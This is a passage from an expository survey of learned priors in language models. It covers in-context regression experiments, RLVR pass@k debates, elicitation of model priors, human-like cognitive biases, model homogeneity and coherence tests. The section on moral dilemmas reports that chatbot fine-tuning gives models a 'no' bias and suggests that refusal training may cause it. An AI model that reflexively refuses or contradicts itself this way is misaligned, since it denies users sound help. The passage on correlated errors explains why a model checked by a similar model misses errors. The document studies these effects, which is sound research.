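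Pretraining on human text achieves part of this without the procedure. Because its training text includes what people say about dogs, a language model can report that the snow rule is silly. But in Christiano's scheme, human judgements of plausibility determine which hypothesis the system uses. In ordinary training, the network's own tendencies determine that, and human judgement is one more thing for it to predict. Relying on human judgement is also a weakness of Christiano's scheme, because people are poor at assigning prior probabilities even to fairly simple statements. A system that relied on their sense of what is plausible would have rejected much of modern physics until the evidence became overwhelming.

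## Training experiments on what a learned prior rules out

Nobody can list all the hypotheses in a language model's training text, so if a model never gives an idea much weight, it is hard to tell whether training ruled the idea out or only made it unlikely. Researchers avoid this problem by training small networks on data they generate themselves, because they then know which possibilities the training data included.

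### Regression with a limited pool of rules

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on number puzzles. Much later work builds on this experiment. Each puzzle has a hidden rule w, a list of eight weights. The network sees up to sixteen pairs made with the same weights, each consisting of eight random numbers x and a target y, which is the weighted sum w·x plus some noise. It has to predict each target before seeing it. At test time the numbers adjusted in training stay fixed, so the network has to work out the rule from the examples it is shown, which researchers call in-context learning.

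Before training, the researchers drew a pool of M rules at random, and every training puzzle used a rule from the pool. They then tested the network on rules from outside it and compared its predictions with those of two ideal Bayesian reasoners. The first gives each rule in the pool a prior probability of 1/M and every other rule zero. Its estimate of the hidden rule is

ŵ = Σ_i w_i exp(−E_i/2σ²) / Σ_i exp(−E_i/2σ²)

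where E_i is the total squared error of rule w_i on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. The second reasoner's prior is the bell-shaped distribution that the pool came from, which allows every possible rule. Its estimates are those of a standard statistical method called ridge regression.

Suppose there is only one weight, the pool contains only the values 1 and 3, and the true value is 2.2. The pool-bound reasoner starts with an estimate of 2, the average. Because 2.2 is closer to 3 than to 1, the examples favour 3 on average, and the reasoner ends up certain of 3. The evidence has moved its estimate further from the truth, while the ridge estimate approaches 2.2. This is a simple example of a dogmatic zero. Noise makes every set of examples possible under both values, so the examples never rule out both and reveal that the true value is missing from the pool.

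With up to about 64 rules in the pool, the network's errors closely matched those of the pool-bound reasoner. It did very well on rules from the pool and badly on new ones. With larger pools, it beat that reasoner on new rules and eventually predicted about as well as ridge regression. To find where the change happened, the researchers trained the network on more puzzles without adding rules. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Extra training made the network more like the pool-bound reasoner just below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it, even though all the training puzzles still used rules from the pool.

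Generalising beyond the pool depends on imperfect learning. The pool contains every rule used in training, so the pool-bound reasoner has the lowest possible training loss, and a network that behaves like ridge regression has a higher one. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in training implicitly favours simpler solutions. In line with this, an explicit penalty on large adjustable numbers lowered the threshold. Adding layers to their smaller network raised it, which suggests that a network with more room to memorise needs a more varied pool. Widening the larger network had no such effect.

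The threshold also grew slowly as the puzzle got harder. It was roughly 16,000 rules for 8 weights, 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32, although the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of weights. A network can thus learn from a finite sample of possibilities to allow for the rest, even when the sample comes nowhere near covering them.

### Longer training and narrower pools

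Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same change in regression, classification, and a task in which the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. But with medium-sized pools, a network first behaved like the open-minded reasoner and then became pool-bound as training went on.

The proposed explanation is a trade-off between fit and simplicity. Memorising the pool fits the training data better but requires a more complex solution, so the network favours the simpler solution early in training and memorises only once it has seen enough data. The time before memorising takes over grows more than proportionally with the size of the pool. A researcher who tested such a network early would wrongly conclude that it was open to new rules.

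It is less clear whether networks always end up memorising if they are trained for long enough. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller network for four times as long, and its threshold did not change. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that above a certain pool size, networks never start memorising. Its networks learned to predict Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend on recent ones. With more than about 256 chains in the pool, the networks could memorise only some of them, and extrapolating the trend suggests that they would memorise none above about 5,000. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) supports the general effect of diversity with theory and experiments. More varied training narrowed the performance gap between seen and unseen tasks for both kinds of learner studied,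 although one kind became less accurate on the tasks it had seen.

A network trained on many rules can still fail on new ones if the training rules are too alike. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats rules as points on a sphere, with training rules drawn from a cap around one pole and test rules from around the opposite pole. Networks performed well on the test rules only once the cap extended about 120 degrees from its pole, well past the equator, and this angle hardly changed with the number of dimensions. Human text has an enormous number of authors, but nobody knows how to measure the equivalent spread of their opinions.

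### Training on random programs

The extreme version of this approach would train a network on every pattern a computer can produce. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried this to approximate the Solomonoff prior. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and ran each for at most 1,000 steps. They then trained networks to predict the programs' outputs, which were up to 256 symbols long. Random sampling produces short programs more often than long ones, so a perfect learner would converge on a version of the Solomonoff prior with limits on program length and running time.

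Larger networks predicted the outputs better, but all of them did worse on the outputs of longer programs. On a simpler family of sources, for which an exact Bayesian predictor exists, the largest transformer matched that predictor. Transformers trained on random programs also became slightly more accurate at tasks they had not trained on, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues did not claim that their networks were universal. They noted that a random program could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, but the sampler was extremely unlikely to produce such a program. Such a prior gives most patterns that people care about a probability above zero, but one too small to be useful.

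In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) sampled 164 million programs from a fixed prior of this kind and looked for arithmetic, geometric, Fibonacci, quadratic and cubic sequences. Of these, they found only arithmetic sequences.

In Cowsik and colleagues' alternative, a second network proposes the programs and earns a reward when their outputs build on what the first network has recently been able to learn. This generator found a geometric sequence by round 256 and the other three missing families by round 512. They estimate that random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds. The learner's predictions of text, images and speech also improved much faster with computing power than those of a learner trained on the fixed prior, though neither trained on any natural data. The networks were small, with under 25 million parameters. They also note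 that, at any scale, facts about a particular world have to come from that world.

Researchers can also design a prior by hand. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a network of 300 million adjustable numbers on the output of small, randomly wired systems, using a new system for every sequence. They then tested it on Wikipedia text in six languages, keeping those numbers fixed. After a million bytes of context, the network's prediction loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language, compared with eight bits if all 256 byte values are treated as equally likely. The network had not been trained on text in any of these languages, but human text did have some influence, because the researchers chose the prior's settings by how well it transferred to natural language.

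The same network did no better than chance at predicting the binary digits of π. Its loss stayed at one bit per digit, even after a million digits. The prior did not exclude π, because random noise in the training systems gives every finite sequence a positive probability, but the network still failed to learn the pattern behind the digits. A Solomonoff predictor would soon have predicted them accurately, because a short program prints them.

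*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that even a nearly perfect learner can predict poorly when the true hypothesis has a low prior weight. Suppose a learned predictor's expected total log loss is at most η bits above that of the ideal Bayesian mixture. Its extra prediction error, averaged over all the hypotheses in the prior, is then at most of order η, but for a single hypothesis with prior weight w it can be of order η/w.

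The proof suggests a simple example. Suppose the mixture gives an opening sequence one chance in a million, and the predictor guesses the next 10,000 binary digits after it by coin flip. This adds at most 10,000 × 1/1,000,000, or 0.01 bits, to the predictor's expected loss, which is too little to notice in training. But if that opening occurs, the predictor wastes up to 10,000 bits. The ideal mixture would lose only about 20 bits in total on a hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a million. The theorem doesn't show that training tends to produce such a predictor, only that one can exist. It still gives developers a reason to train deliberately on rare but important cases, because doing so raises the weight of those cases.

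### Pass@k and the base model's reach

Post-training can widen or narrow the range of answers a model produces in practice. In theory, reinforcement learning can make even a very unlikely answer much more likely, provided the model ever samples it. Researchers have tested this mostly with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses automatic checks of mathematical answers and code.

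Their main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a single answer is right with probability p, and the samples are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts, its pass@1 is 1 percent, but its pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, is 92 percent. If it succeeds only once in 100,000 attempts on average, its pass@256 is about 0.3 percent. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably the model solves a problem, while pass@k for large k roughly measures whether it can solve the problem at all.

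Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the original models caught up and overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

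Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one benchmark. The base model had reached at least one correct answer by valid reasoning on 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model on 23. They concluded that RLVR had made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, did raise performance at every k they tried.

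The evidence that the base model already contained the trained model's reasoning is more limited, since that analysis used only two problems. The experiments also used nucleus sampling at 95 percent, which sets the probability of the least likely tokens to zero, so some answers could not have been sampled however large k was.

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared which individual questions models solved before and after reinforcement learning. Because softmax gives every finite answer some probability, they count a question as within a model's "empirical support" if at least one sampled answer passes the check. They sampled thousands of answers per question on most benchmarks. One of their main test cases came from ProRL, a project that continued reinforcement learning for unusually long to extend what a model could do. ProRL's second version solved 48 questions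 that the starting model had failed, and failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Both solved another 2,388.

The pattern varied between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised single-attempt success from 12 to 96 percent, but with 2,048 attempts the starting and trained models both reached 100 percent. On a puzzle about counting legs, training raised single-attempt success from 4 to 28 percent, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40 percent and the trained model 30 percent. On three other tasks, the first ProRL version still outperformed the starting model at the largest number of attempts shown.

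Wu and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to reasoning written by Claude Sonnet 4. On competition problems that neither model solved, perplexity rose from 8.76 before training to 14.91 after it. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so a 100-token passage with those averages would become about 10²³ times less likely. Other wordings of the same reasoning might have lost less probability, but this is how post-training could turn a small probability into a near-zero one.

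### Replies to the ceiling claim

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 answers is right, can hide real gains. RLVR typically samples about eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it can leave the model with fewer ways of answering. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

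They then trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Their checker gives wrong answers a negative reward, so training can lower the probability of failed attempts and leave more for answers the model has never sampled. The model therefore doesn't always need to sample a success before it can learn to solve a problem. Ordinary RLVR also made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, though more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. The base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solvable problems, since a model with a success rate of one in 1,000 would fail 256 times in a row about 77 percent of the time.

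Other replies change how long training lasts or what it includes. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training favours answers that already work and may narrow the model's reach, while prolonged training can widen it. The ProRL counts show that long training does not guarantee a net gain. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for three model families. Its method finds problems near or beyond the model's limit, has a teacher guide the model on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model learned, so the new reasoning comes from the teacher.

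By late 2026, the disagreement was mainly over how to interpret the losses. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) holds that when a base model overtakes its trained version at large k, the crossover reflects how training has shifted probability between problems, not an absolute limit on what the base model can become. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a way to protect rare successes during training, but says that widening a model's reach takes something more, such as distillation, a curriculum, search or tools. The evidence fits the moderate view that ordinary RLVR mostly makes reachable answers reliable and loses some rare ones, and that different training can do better.

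### From solved problems to beliefs

In 2026, AI systems settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades. They can evidently reach answers that no one had written down, but this does not show that reinforcement learning put those answers within reach, because search and checking can make an improbable proof easy to find without changing the model's probabilities. Suppose that a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. The chance of producing the whole proof in one go is about one in 10³⁰¹. If a program can check each step and the model can retry the wrong ones, the same model needs only about 2,000 attempts at single steps to complete the proof.

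No program can check the hypotheses that worried Bostrom, such as that the universe is infinite or that mind-body dualism is true, so post-training on them has to rely on what graders think of the answers. The regression tasks were also easier than these questions. Their new rules came from the same distribution as the training rules, and sixteen examples were enough to estimate eight weights fairly well. A correct theory of consciousness might resemble nothing in the training text, and the evidence for it might be indirect and disputed.

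The small experiments show that a learned prior can be dogmatic in effect even though nobody chose it. A network trained in the ordinary way on 64 rules behaved as though no others were possible. It is much harder to say which side of the threshold a language model is on for a given question, because nobody knows what counts as a separate task in a body of text, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge.

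Pass@k cannot settle this, because it measures whether at least one of k sampled answers is correct, not how much credence the model gives the correct answer. A model that answers a yes-or-no question at random has a pass@10 of 99.9 percent.

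## Studies that elicit models' priors and compare them with people's

Psychologists have long used methods for measuring expectations that people hold but cannot state. For example, most people have a sense of how long a film lasts or how long a 40-year-old man will live, but few could write down a probability for every possible answer. Researchers have adapted these methods to elicit priors from language models.

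### Iterated in-context learning

An estimate of how long a forty-year-old man will live depends on the evidence that he has reached forty and on prior expectations about how long men live. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used a chain of questions to isolate the prior expectations of GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023). They told the model a man's current age and asked what age he might reach. If it answered 78, a program picked a new current age at random between 1 and 78 and asked again. The new answer set the range for the next random age. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds each and treated the final answers as samples from GPT-4's prior.

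The method relies on a result about Bayesian reasoners. Let h be the man's lifespan and d his current age. Each round makes two random draws:

d ~ P(d | h), then h′ ~ P(h′ | d)

The program makes the first draw and the model makes the second. If h already follows the prior P(h), then d follows P(d), the overall distribution of current ages, and the probability of a new answer h′ is

Σ_d P(h′ | d) × P(d) = P(h′)

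The answers therefore keep following the prior distribution. Under mild conditions, a chain that starts anywhere else approaches the same distribution. Rumours change in a similar way, because each retelling loses some of the original facts and the tellers fill the gaps with what they find plausible.

This works only if the respondent draws its answers at random from its posterior. Zhu and Griffiths therefore ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 1, the setting that samples each token with the probability the model assigns it.

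GPT-4 did tasks that psychologists had already given to people. In one, it read how often a gene was active in 16 DNA fragments without a certain protein and in 16 fragments with it, then estimated how strongly the protein affected the gene. The resulting prior looked much like the human one, and it still did when four other cover stories replaced the one about genes. GPT-4's priors for everyday quantities, including film running times and cake baking times, peaked at about the same values as people's. All these comparisons were made by eye, because the human results were available only as graphs.

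Zhu and Griffiths also checked whether the elicited prior could predict GPT-4's answers to new questions about causes. For causes that produce an effect, its predictions correlated with the answers at 0.86, but a flat prior, which treats all causal strengths as equally likely, reached 0.85. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 for the elicited prior and 0.72 for the flat one. The elicited prior contained some information about GPT-4's judgements, but not much.

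GPT-4's prior for the length of pharaohs' reigns was more accurate than people's. People overestimate these reigns, apparently because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt. Historical texts record how long the pharaohs ruled, so a model trained on them can do better than the average person's intuition.

### Dates for superhuman AI, and false priors

Zhu and Griffiths then applied the method to events that have not happened. They told GPT-4 that human-level AI had arrived in a given year and asked when superhuman AI would follow. The program then picked a new year for human-level AI at random between 2024 and GPT-4's answer. The chains settled on a median of 2042 for superhuman AI. Similar chains gave 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. AI experts surveyed in 2023 gave a 50 percent chance of superhuman AI by 2047, but GPT-4's agreement with them may only reflect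 text about the subject in its training data.

The procedure can also produce a date that doesn't reflect any belief the model has. Suppose a model has no belief about when human-level or superhuman AI will arrive, but always answers that superhuman AI will come ten years after whatever year it is given for human-level AI. On average, the program's random year falls halfway between 2024 and the model's last answer, and the model adds ten years. The answers settle at an average of 2044, because halfway from 2024 to 2044 is 2034, and adding ten gives 2044 again.

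Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found a similar problem in a coin-tossing task from the 2024 experiments. In that task, GPT-4 read the results of ten tosses and predicted the number of heads in 100 more, and the program used the predicted proportion of heads to simulate the next ten. The chains drifted towards all heads or all tails, as though GPT-4 expected most coins to be completely biased. Psychologists had already found the same U-shaped pattern in people.

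However, a model that just repeats the proportion it has seen would also produce this pattern. Given six heads in ten, it predicts 60 in 100. The next ten simulated tosses might include seven heads, so it then predicts 70. If a run of ten comes up all heads, the program simulates a coin that always lands heads, and the chain stays there permanently, as it does after a run of all tails. Chance changes the proportion at each step but leaves its average the same, so the share of chains that end in all heads equals the average starting proportion. Zhu and Griffiths started their chains at 30, 50 and 70 percent heads, so a model that only copied would have produced a roughly symmetrical U.

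Cui and Yu varied the chain's starting point to distinguish a real prior from copying. The starting point eventually stops affecting a chain that samples from a real prior, but it continues to affect a chain of copies. Of the six models they tested, GPT-4o mini behaved as copying predicts. Llama 3.1 70B and two Claude models each settled on a single distribution from every starting point, and for both Claude models it was centred on a fair coin. GPT-4o nearly always ended at all heads, because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could get stuck only at the other end. They did not test the original GPT-4, so its coin prior is doubtful but not refuted. On lifespans, all six models converged from different starting ages, which makes the human-like results on everyday quantities more credible.

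### Priors inferred from benchmark answers

A chain of questions is unnecessary if researchers can read the probabilities that a model gives to a fixed set of answers. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, did this with three small models, which had between one and four billion parameters. They treated each answer as the sum of a prior shared by all questions, the evidence in the particular question, and noise:

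y_i = u + δ_i + noise

Here y_i contains the log-odds that the model gives to the possible answers to question i, u is the prior in the same form, and δ_i is the evidence. To isolate u, the researchers used questions that contained no evidence. For example, they showed the models random letters, described them as text encrypted by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and asked for the size of the shift. All 26 shifts were equally likely, but each model gave some clearly higher probabilities than others. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one small shift, possibly because the cipher traditionally attributed to Julius Caesar used a shift of three.

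They then turned to BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes, and used questions whose context did not contain enough information to settle the answer. A model could choose the stereotyped answer, its opposite, or "unknown". On age, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B both had high bias scores and gave "unknown" a low probability, but Gemma favored the stereotyped answer over its opposite much more strongly than Llama did. On religion, Gemma gave most of its probability to "unknown", and its positive bias score came from how it divided the rest between the other two answers.

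The questions contain no evidence, so the inferred prior is little more than the average of the log-odds, though it usefully summarizes a model's default answers. The method would reveal more on questions that contain evidence, but researchers would then have to specify how strong that evidence is.

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine models to state whole distributions. In the main task, they described a traveller by age and education, named a departure airport, and asked how likely each of 300 US airports was to be the destination. They call the distribution that a model reproducibly gives for a described situation its implicit world prior. They put each question to a model up to 20 times. The model's five most likely destinations settled after a few answers, while the unlikely ones kept changing.

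Different models favoured very different destinations. Huang and colleagues measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. The divergence averaged 0.36 to 0.50 between Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Changing prompt details, such as the traveller's age, moved a model's distribution by 0.13 to 0.33. The overlap between two Llama models' top five destinations averaged only 0.08 to 0.12, where 1 means identical lists. In a single context, the divergences between model sizes were 0.14 to 0.28 in the Qwen and Mistral families and 0.17 to 0.33 in the Llama family.

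The experiment included no real travellers, so it cannot show which model was closest to people. But two models with such different favourites cannot both closely match the same travellers, so training on human text does not guarantee a human-like prior, even on an ordinary subject.

### Stated priors and the priors a model uses

A model's stated distribution may also differ from the one behind its predictions. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) compared the two on medical data in *AutoElicit*. They wanted priors for simple linear models, which predict an illness by multiplying each of a patient's measurements by a weight and adding the results. To get the stated prior, they asked GPT-3.5 for its best guess at each weight and its uncertainty, using 100 wordings of each task. To estimate the prior behind its predictions, they told GPT-3.5 to predict outcomes for invented patients as a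 linear model would, without showing it any real cases, and calculated which weights would best reproduce those predictions.

The two priors differed on all five medical datasets. The difference ranged from 0.15 for thyroid disease to 0.39 for urinary tract infections, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The weights behind GPT-3.5's predictions were often close to zero, as if the measurements hardly mattered.

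The stated priors were much more informative. In a study of people with dementia, researchers using them instead of uninformative priors could have built an accurate model more than six months sooner. The model was for predicting urinary infections, and the infection data were private, so GPT-3.5 could not have memorised them. Capstick and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 had relevant knowledge but failed to use it in its own predictions. If so, this is the opposite of the usual fear that a model sounds sensible but secretly acts on something worse. The practical result is similar, though, because a researcher who read only the stated prior would have expected better predictions than GPT-3.5 made. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found a smaller gap between stated beliefs and behaviour in stronger ones.

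### Human errors in models

A model that learns people's expectations might also learn their mistakes, including their tendency to ignore priors, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive and only one of them will be ill, so a person who tests positive has about a 2 percent chance of having the disease. People often say 95 percent because they ignore how rare the disease is.

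Another well-known mistake is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) gives models the standard example. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Many people choose the second answer, but no prior can make it correct, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

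*CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found both errors in GPT-4 at rates comparable to people's. It also reports that describing a problem in counts of people, as in the 1,000 patients above, reduces base-rate neglect in humans and models. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) concludes that models reproduce human biases across many tasks, but the studies it cites as evidence are from 2023 and 2024.

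*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) repeated such tests on the latest commercial models and did not find the errors that earlier studies had reported. This is good evidence that newer models do better on the classic questions, but weaker evidence that the underlying tendency has gone. Textbooks have explained the Linda problem for decades, so the correct answer probably appears many times in a model's training data. A vivid description could still bias a model's answer to a question that textbooks don't cover. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) also argue, in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, that removing a bias does not necessarily produce good judgement.

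Some biases are stronger in models than in people. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than the same harm caused by doing nothing. They also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates this with someone who is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, but also when asked whether to stay on the call, which contradicts its first answer.

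The models in that study, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are now old. Such answers can also depend on small details of presentation. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgements, and they concluded that earlier findings about those judgements could not be upheld. The "no" bias is one such effect of wording. The omission bias is harder to dismiss as an effect of wording if it appears under both wordings, and Cheung and colleagues' design makes it possible to check this.

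### Where the biases come from

If models take their biases from human text, those biases should depend mainly on pretraining. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this by fine-tuning OLMo-7B and T5-11B each on both models' instruction data. They repeated each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 biases.

Most of the tests came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark of 30,000 tests. Each test compares a neutral question with one designed to trigger a bias. For example, the neutral question might ask what share of a budget to spend on something, while the other version first asks whether the share should be more than 74 percent. If the second version produces higher answers, the model is biased towards the number mentioned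 in the question.

The models grouped more clearly by pretraining than by fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. The score was 0.104 when they grouped models by pretrained model, 0.028 by instruction data, and 0.014 at random. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

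Pretraining explains more than the instruction data does, but even 0.104 is a low score, so much remains unexplained. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining text, so the experiment cannot show whether the biases came from human writing or from the learning tendencies of the two networks.

Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without chatbot fine-tuning and traced both the omission bias and the "no" bias to the fine-tuning. This is compatible with Itzhak and colleagues' finding, although it seems to be the opposite. On the three biases for which Itzhak and colleagues report scores before fine-tuning, both base models scored close to zero, between −0.03 and 0.09, and larger scores appeared only after fine-tuning. On one of these biases, OLMo then scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50, and most models kept the same direction of bias when fine-tuned on the other model's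 data. Pretraining may therefore determine which biases a model is disposed to show, while fine-tuning makes them appear.

Fine-tuning might also create biases that no human text would suggest. The controlled swap used only supervised examples, but commercial assistants also go through reinforcement learning. Training an assistant to refuse dangerous requests could plausibly leave it with a general preference for "no". If so, more accurate pretraining text would not remove that bias.

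### How alike different models are

Models that learn from much the same text may end up with much the same priors. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a set of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

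Jiang and colleagues warned that combining several models may not produce real diversity if the models share training priors. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that the similarity scores needed a better comparison, because two answers to the same request share a subject and often a format even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still had similarity scores above 0.8, a threshold Jiang and colleagues had used for convergence. Pairs of the original answers exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. Neither study collected answers from people, so they don't show whether 50 humans would have been more varied.

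Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. They disputed the claim that the answers formed two clusters, but the answers they collected were hardly more varied. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5 percent compared time to a river. The answers about time were among the least varied for the 12 subjects they tried.

These results contrast with the airport experiment, in which even models from one family gave different top answers. This may be because models agree most where human text is repetitive. Writers have compared time to a river for centuries, but few have discussed where a young graduate from Indianapolis is likely to fly. The methods also differ, since the airport experiment compares stated probabilities rather than the meaning of written answers. How similar two models are may therefore depend heavily on the question.

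Similarity could also increase as more training text comes from models. When each generation of a model learns from the previous one's output, training becomes a chain like the one Zhu and Griffiths built from questions. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof that such chains steadily amplify the biases in the prior if the learners are approximately Bayesian. In its own fine-tuning experiments, the changes were less steady, and some features of language rose and fell. Fresh human text or any other check on the facts would interrupt the chain.

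### Why a shared prior makes errors coincide

Similar answers do no harm when they are correct. The danger is that models with the same prior will be wrong about the same things. Suppose that two models each make an error on 10 percent of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 percent. More generally, if each has an error rate of e and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

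e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

With a correlation of 0.5, both models are wrong on 5.5 percent of questions. A developer who uses the second model to check the first would then miss more than half of the first model's errors, even if the second always reports a disagreement.

Adding more models does not solve the problem. If n forecasts each have an error variance of σ² and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

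σ²/n + ρσ² × (1 − 1/n)

The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second approaches ρσ². Averaging 100 independent forecasts that are each typically wrong by 10 points reduces the typical error to 1 point. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error falls only to about 7 points. Bostrom's suggestion of mixing many diverse priors would therefore help much less if the models in the mixture were trained on the same text. The hivemind studies give a reason to suspect that errors are correlated, but they do not measure ρ, because their requests have no correct answers.

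### What likeness to people is worth

The examples of the pharaohs and the date of superhuman AI show that the value of a human-like prior depends heavily on where the human expectations came from. People who write about baking have usually eaten the results, and readers complain about recipes with badly wrong baking times, so a model that learns from such writing learns expectations that experience has corrected. Historians' records similarly correct popular mistakes about the length of ancient reigns. On subjects like these, a prior learned from text is a good starting point and can be better than a typical person's.

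Nobody has observed the arrival of superhuman AI or counted how many universes are infinite, so on such questions a model can learn from text what people have said but not whether they were right. A prior could closely match human opinion and still give the truth almost no probability. Even with a less extreme prior, a model must respond to evidence properly, and Capstick and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did not always do so. After seeing the same number of examples from two medical datasets, it updated much as Bayes' rule requires on diabetes but not on heart disease.

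A model's similarity to people also makes some of its errors harder to notice. Almost any user can see a mistake in simple arithmetic, but a user who would neglect the same base rate as the model will find its answer reasonable. A human reviewer who shares the model's error checks its work no more independently than a second model trained on the same text would.

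## Tests of whether models' probabilities are coherent and respond to evidence

Bostrom pictured an AI that draws all its conclusions from a single prior. Such an AI could be badly wrong, but its answers to related questions would have to be consistent. If a language model's answers are inconsistent, they do not come from a single prior, and it is less clear what a badly chosen prior would be.

### Dutch books

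The standard test of coherence comes from betting. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to a dry day. She treats each probability as a fair price, in dollars, for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A bookmaker sells her both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one pays, so she gets $1 back and loses 10 cents whatever the weather. If her probabilities had added to 0.9, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her and made the same profit.

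A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite set of probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when it is coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could have produced all of them.

Researchers can use the guaranteed profit as a measure of incoherence without placing any bets. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculate the largest profit that someone could guarantee per unit staked:

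max_b min_j Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i), with Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1

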